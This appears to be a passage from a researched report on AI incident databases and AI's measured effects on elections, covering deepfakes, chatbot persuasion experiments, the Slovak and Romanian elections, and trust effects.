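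In a later pilot study for the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on each of ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Such a score is usually called "fair". Several of the eight language models tested matched or exceeded it.

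This is weaker support for the tracker than it may seem. The models only had to match a low human score, and the comparison slightly favoured them. The researchers compared the two experts with each other before discussion, but compared the models with the consensus the experts reached afterwards. A consensus should contain fewer individual slips, so it is easier to agree with. Claude Opus 4.6, the most consistent model, repeated its own classifications 94 percent of the time on average, but a model can be consistently wrong.

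The pilot is even less informative about political harm. It pooled all ten harm types, from physical injury to privacy, into one severity score and gave no separate figure for democratic norms. The researchers picked the ten incidents to represent MIT's seven risk domains, so only a few can have been about elections. They plan a larger study, and the tracker's overview, *How is AI harming us?*, still says that no systematic validation has been completed.

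### How the tracker rates harm to democracy

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) analysed the tracker's data as of 10 June 2026, which covered 1,498 incidents. Each incident had three ratings for the severity of harm to democracy, covering harm directly associated with the incident, secondary harm and harm that the model inferred. The paper does not publish the number of incidents at each severity level, but it condenses the ratings of each type into a score that rises as more incidents receive high ratings.

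Democracy scored 0.274 for direct harm, sixth of the ten categories. This was well below malicious content at 0.359 and not far above environmental harm, the lowest at 0.250. A category would score 0.25 if every incident were rated 1, "negligible", and democracy's score corresponds to an average direct rating of about 1.14. The data also allows a rating of 0, but if hardly any incidents received it, at most about one in seven can have been rated above "negligible".

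The score for inferred harm to democracy was somewhat higher, at 0.300. As in most other categories, the model identified more harm when it went beyond what the reports directly described. A second annotator would find these inferred ratings the hardest to check.

In their main finding, Giudici and colleagues list democracy among the five categories with the strongest "concentration", and suggest that these may deserve closer examination. Concentration here means that the ratings bunch together at certain levels, which can be the lowest ones. They warn that a high value does not indicate greater severity or prevalence. Environmental harm came first on this measure although almost all of its ratings were negligible.

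### What the counts leave out

Even with better coding, AIID incident counts would not measure how common political harm is. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that an incident count combines how readily people report incidents, how widely people use AI, and how often using it causes harm. If journalists become more interested in deepfakes during an election year, the count can rise even if the number of deepfakes does not.

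Mengesha and colleagues' study of chatbots and self-harm shows that a count can mislead. The number of matching incidents in the AIID rose from two in 2024 to twelve in 2025. They estimated that the number of US conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it also rose from 2.4 million to 4 million. But the number of conversations in which users sought support related to self-harm roughly tripled, so the share with bad responses fell by almost half.

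A similar calculation for elections would need an estimate of how many voters encountered AI-made political content. It would also need to include failed attempts, which people who run covert campaigns have no reason to report. Mengesha and colleagues had this problem with other deliberate harms and could not classify the trend in deepfake scams.

The AIID depends on English-language news, so it also covers sudden, dramatic events better than slow or diffuse harm. The robocall was newsworthy because it involved a president's voice, a magician and an imminent vote, and the AIID holds 15 reports on it. A similar call in a local election in a country with little English-language press might not appear in the database at all.

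Even the number of incidents in a campaign depends partly on how journalists report it. Paeth and colleagues describe disinformation operations that run for years, change form and cross borders. Database editors can give a deepfake its own entry if the press covers it in detail, but hundreds of false items may become one incident if reporters describe only the wider operation. The robocall also counts as one incident, although it went to thousands of people.

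Some political harms never form an incident. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) call these "standing conditions" in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*. Their examples include the erosion of information integrity, which has no clear beginning or end and may do little damage on any one occasion. Asking whether the harm would have happened without the AI doesn't help much here, because removing any single post or conversation would change almost nothing.

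Gomez and colleagues found that grouping related cases can recover part of what is lost when each is coded separately. They combined four AIID entries, including incident 884, on influence operations funded by Russian military intelligence, and judged that the group warranted an international response. They could recognise the pattern with their framework only because intelligence analysts, journalists and independent auditors had already connected the operations, which data from the AI systems would not have revealed.

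One proposal for continuous harm is to watch for abnormal changes instead of counting events, much as banks monitor fraud losses against an expected level. This would suit a slow decline in the quality of political information better than an incident database does. But it requires an agreed definition of the harm and a reliable baseline, and neither currently exists.

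## How much have AI incidents affected elections?

No public evidence shows that AI-made content decided a national election, but such evidence would be hard to get. Researchers can count deepfakes, but they seldom know how many voters saw one and can hardly ever tell whether it changed anyone's vote. Since late 2025 there has also been strong evidence that conversations with AI change political attitudes, though it comes from experiments rather than campaigns.

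### How much AI content circulated in 2024

By May 2024, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, had found AI-enabled interference in 19 of 112 national elections, according to King's College London's *AI-enabled influence operations* (2024). Some of the 112 had not yet taken place, so the number could still rise. Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results* reports that the researchers then confirmed 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the 2024 UK general election and 11 in the European votes they studied. They found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate" volumes in the US presidential campaign, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

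Many political uses of AI that year involved no attempt to deceive. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed every case that WIRED magazine had collected worldwide and found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78. For example, one Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 were financial scams, which leaves 35 cases of political deception.

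Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that making each of the deceptive items without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. They also cite the News Literacy Project, which counted seven times as many uses of "cheap fakes", misleading media made without AI, as of AI content in misinformation about the US election. In PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, Harvard's Bruce Schneier said that two of the campaign's biggest late falsehoods, about pet-eating and hurricane relief, did not depend on AI either.

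Seventy-eight cases is surprisingly few for a year of elections around the world, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the database may have missed many. A similar list from the German Marshall Fund had 133 cases but covered a longer period. Like the AIID, these lists leave out cases that nobody reported.

The low numbers may also have a social cause. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) argues that influencers and consultants often make their use of AI obvious, or use it to promote a candidate, because hidden attacks carry legal and reputational risks. If so, this restraint could disappear once campaigns stop fearing those risks.

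### Germany in 2025 and the US midterms in 2026

Three alleged Russian operations targeted Germany's federal election of February 2025 with deepfake videos and fake news sites. The AI Incident Database's *Electoral integrity* page lists them together as incident 929 and reports that Germany's domestic intelligence agency called the scale unprecedented. The incident's title describes the campaigns as "reportedly disrupting" the election, but the summary covers only what the operators published and probably wanted, with no estimate of the effect on voters.

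AI became an ordinary campaign tool in the United States. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, a research group that tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by mid-October 2026, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The project called its figure "almost certainly" too low. *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) had reported much smaller totals only days earlier.

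These sums do not measure deception. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) reports that Republican groups accounted for about 80 percent of the messages, and that many relied on humour and exaggeration. One showed a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles as Batman, which presumably did not mislead viewers. Others were nastier, including one that showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic candidate for the Senate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

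Covert operations continued alongside the open campaigning. In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were trying to place almost 100 fabricated articles, under the names of seven invented reporters, in smaller news outlets around the world. A researcher quoted in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) said that some legitimate outlets published them. Publication does not show how many people read the articles.

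### Who saw it?

Social media companies hold the best data on exposure, and researchers have lost access to much of it. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, by a New York University team, had to rely on the platforms' advertising archives, which have gaps, and on examples the public sent in. Few political consultants contributed, perhaps because voters dislike AI in campaigns.

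One alternative to relying on press coverage is to create dummy accounts and record what appears in their feeds. For a report published by LSE, researchers collected 402 pieces of visual misinformation this way in Belgium, France, the UK and the US. But a dummy account has no friends or history, so its feed may differ a lot from a real voter's.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey in which only 8 percent of US adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. But a survey by a political consultants' foundation, which Xinhua also reports, found that about two in five voters had received election details through an AI search summary. The results probably differ so much because people see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot.

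Those users mostly read correct information. Bode and Groome report an audit in which chatbots and search summaries correctly answered about 92 to 95 percent of questions about when, where and how to vote, with lower accuracy in Spanish. The remaining 5 to 8 percent is still a high error rate for facts such as polling dates.

### What the persuasion experiments found

Two large studies from December 2025 tested whether talking to AI changes political views. The larger one, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, in *Science*), covered 76,977 UK adults recruited through a paid survey platform. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations spanned 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. The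 researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

| Condition | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| Average across the conditions tested | 9.4 |
| Model told only to be as persuasive as it could | 8.3 |
| Model told to use facts and evidence | 10.6 |
| Estimated most persuasive combination of methods | 15.9 |
| The same combination, for people who disagreed at first | 26.5 |

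GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive when it talked with people than when they read a 200-word message it had written. One month later, 36 to 42 percent of the conversations' effect remained.

Tailoring messages to each voter, often a central fear about AI propaganda, made them less than half a point more persuasive on average. The number of checkable claims a model made had the largest effect. Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81 percent of all claims as accurate, but the most persuasive methods tended to produce more errors. In the most persuasive combination of methods, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate. The errors do not seem to have made the messages more persuasive, since a model told to fabricate information was no more convincing than one told to use facts.

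Smaller groups could also use this technology to influence elections. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a second model to pick the most persuasive of several candidate replies. With its help, a small, freely available model was at least as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o that cost far more to build. A propagandist would therefore not need a leading company's system or have to get around its safeguards.

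The second study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, was about candidates and not just issues. Chatbots moved prospective voters in three countries towards the candidate they liked less, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the US experiment, before the 2024 presidential election, this worked for both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Petrova (2025) reports in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that the effects were often larger than those of television advertisements. The chatbots also made more inaccurate claims when they argued for right-wing positions, which Vargiu and Nai (2025) single out as a concern in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*.

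A later paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), found that AI was more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of a persuasion tournament and even elite debaters, including four world champions. But people resist a source they distrust. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that ChatGPT was worse at correcting economic misconceptions when participants believed it was politically biased. A chatbot that openly worked for a party might well have the same problem, while one that hid its affiliation would not.

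Evidence on deepfakes is more modest. Researchers at Utah Valley University found that they swayed opinion about as well as genuine video, according to KSL's *AI deepfake media can sway public opinion as effectively as real media*. Unlike genuine video, though, a deepfake can show viewers something that never happened.

### Why an effect in an experiment is not an effect on votes

Participants in Hackenburg's study were paid and had agreed to a conversation. They could leave after two exchanges, but most stayed longer. Those in Lin's study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real political environments. Voters outside a study have other demands on their time, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that people's willingness to sit through a long, fact-heavy political discussion is perhaps the most important limit on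 AI persuasion.

A rough calculation shows how much reach matters. If 5 percent of an electorate had such a conversation and moved ten points on average, the average shift across all voters would be half a point, falling to about a fifth of a point a month later. A half-point shift also doesn't mean that half a percent of voters changed sides, since someone can go from 30 to 40 on the scale and still vote as before. The other party could also use a chatbot. But a campaign that could find undecided voters in a very close race would not need a large average effect to change the result.

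The reassuring findings of 2024 are similarly limited, because they mostly concern images, videos and recordings. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument about cost works well for those, since hiring a voice actor for one recording costs little. But human canvassers would need 150,000 hours to hold a million nine-minute conversations, while an AI system could hold them all at once. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* reports that campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way conversations with voters, so the older studies are a poor guide to what such systems might do.

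### Has AI changed a result?

The Turing Institute found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. Stockwell explains in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* that there was little such content compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who consumed it often already agreed with it. The Abundance Institute reached the same conclusion about the US election from about 42 weeks of data.

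The institute's researchers had earlier asked whether AI prevented a candidate who was expected to win from winning. That test can detect a large upset but not an effect of one or two points, because polls are often wrong by more than that.

Assessments of the 2026 midterms are still early and mostly journalistic. In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, written for NPR, Javaid (2026) pointed to heavy Republican losses and to James Talarico, a Democrat who won the Senate race in Texas although he was among the candidates most often deepfaked. This counts against the idea that such advertisements overwhelm a campaign. But the results alone can't show whether the advertisements changed the margins, because without them Talarico might have won by more and the Republicans might have lost by more.

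People who believe that a deepfake has decided an election usually cite Slovakia's parliamentary election of 30 September 2023. Two days before the vote, during a legally required pause in campaigning, a recording spread in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and a journalist seemed to discuss rigging the election. Both said the recording was fake, and fact-checkers found signs of AI manipulation. Robert Fico's party Smer then won with about 23 percent of the vote, against 18 percent for Progressive Slovakia.

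The claim that the recording decided the election is unproven and rather unlikely, although the suspicion is reasonable because the timing left little opportunity to respond. The recording may have lost Progressive Slovakia some votes, but to change who came first, it would have had to keep more than a fifth of the party's supporters at home or make about one in eight switch to Smer. There is no public evidence of a shift that large, and Smer was already narrowly ahead in several late polls. Even if Smer had come second, the two other parties Fico needed for a majority could still have chosen him.

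Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider who had declared no campaign spending, unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The Constitutional Court first confirmed the result, but it annulled the whole election on 6 December, after the president declassified intelligence reports about coordinated TikTok accounts and paid influencers.

The judges cited undeclared funding, unequal treatment of the candidates, and the non-transparent use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence in the campaign. They did not identify a decisive deepfake or estimate how many votes AI changed. AI's clearest role was probably in TikTok's recommendation algorithm. Coordinated accounts allegedly exploited it to make Georgescu more visible, but it is unknown whether he would have won the round without that help. After the annulment, the authorities barred him from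 the repeat election in May 2025, which Nicușor Dan won. There is therefore better evidence that fear of manipulation, partly by AI, affected who became president than that the manipulation itself did.

### Effects on trust

A politician caught on a genuine recording can now call it a deepfake. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and even Kapoor and Narayanan, who are sceptical about most fears of AI misinformation, count it among the real dangers. In August 2024 Trump falsely claimed that Harris's campaign had used AI to create the crowd in a photograph of one of its rallies. Many people had filmed that crowd, but a recording of a private conversation would be much harder to prove genuine.

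Honest mistakes have the same effect. During the 2024 British election, a video of the MP Rachael Maskell looked fake because the sound and lip movements did not match, but Verdict reports that it was a genuine speech from 2015. Stockwell describes how people wrongly claimed that a candidate in the same election did not exist because his profile picture seemed to have been edited with AI, and he received online abuse. Chatbots are little help in such cases. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a US policy institute, most could not recognise AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had made the item themselves.

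Labels can also increase distrust. Researchers for the consultants' foundation added AI disclaimers to real and fake videos and found that viewers became more sceptical of the message, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*. That scepticism is useful when the video is fake, but if a platform labels a real video by mistake, the disclaimer discredits true information, much as Facebook's warnings did in Nigeria.

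All this is good evidence of confusion in particular cases, but weaker evidence that AI has lowered trust in elections overall. That trust also depends on polarisation, the decline of local journalism and what politicians say about the vote.

### Were the fears overstated?

The prediction that deepfakes would swing elections in 2024 was overstated. The best evidence is that there was little deceptive AI content compared with other falsehoods. The absence of a proven effect is weaker evidence, because poor data could explain it. Kapoor and Narayanan add that misinformation mostly reaches people who want to believe it, so more of it competes for the same audience, and crude fakes are good enough for that audience. They concede that this applies best to polarised countries where the main parties already reach most voters.

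Critics of the outcome studies are right that those studies could have missed some effects. Stockwell considers the risk of a changed result higher in local elections than in national ones, because local elections attract fewer fact-checkers and their voters may have weaker loyalties. Some damage also occurs long before anyone votes. Several British women in politics described their distress at pornographic deepfakes of themselves, and The Strategist's *AI disinformation* (2024) warns that such harassment could discourage people from standing. A study of results would miss candidates who never ran. The fear is plausible and individual testimony supports it, but nobody has yet measured how many candidates have withdrawn.

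Better access to platform data would help resolve part of this dispute by letting researchers establish who saw a deepfake and compare them with similar voters who did not. Stockwell, who found it reassuring that no election result had changed, still called urgently for this access in UKTN's *AI content amplified harmful narratives in year of elections, report claims* (2024). Private conversations with chatbots would be harder to study, because each voter gets a different message and no public copy remains for fact-checkers to find or incident databases to record.
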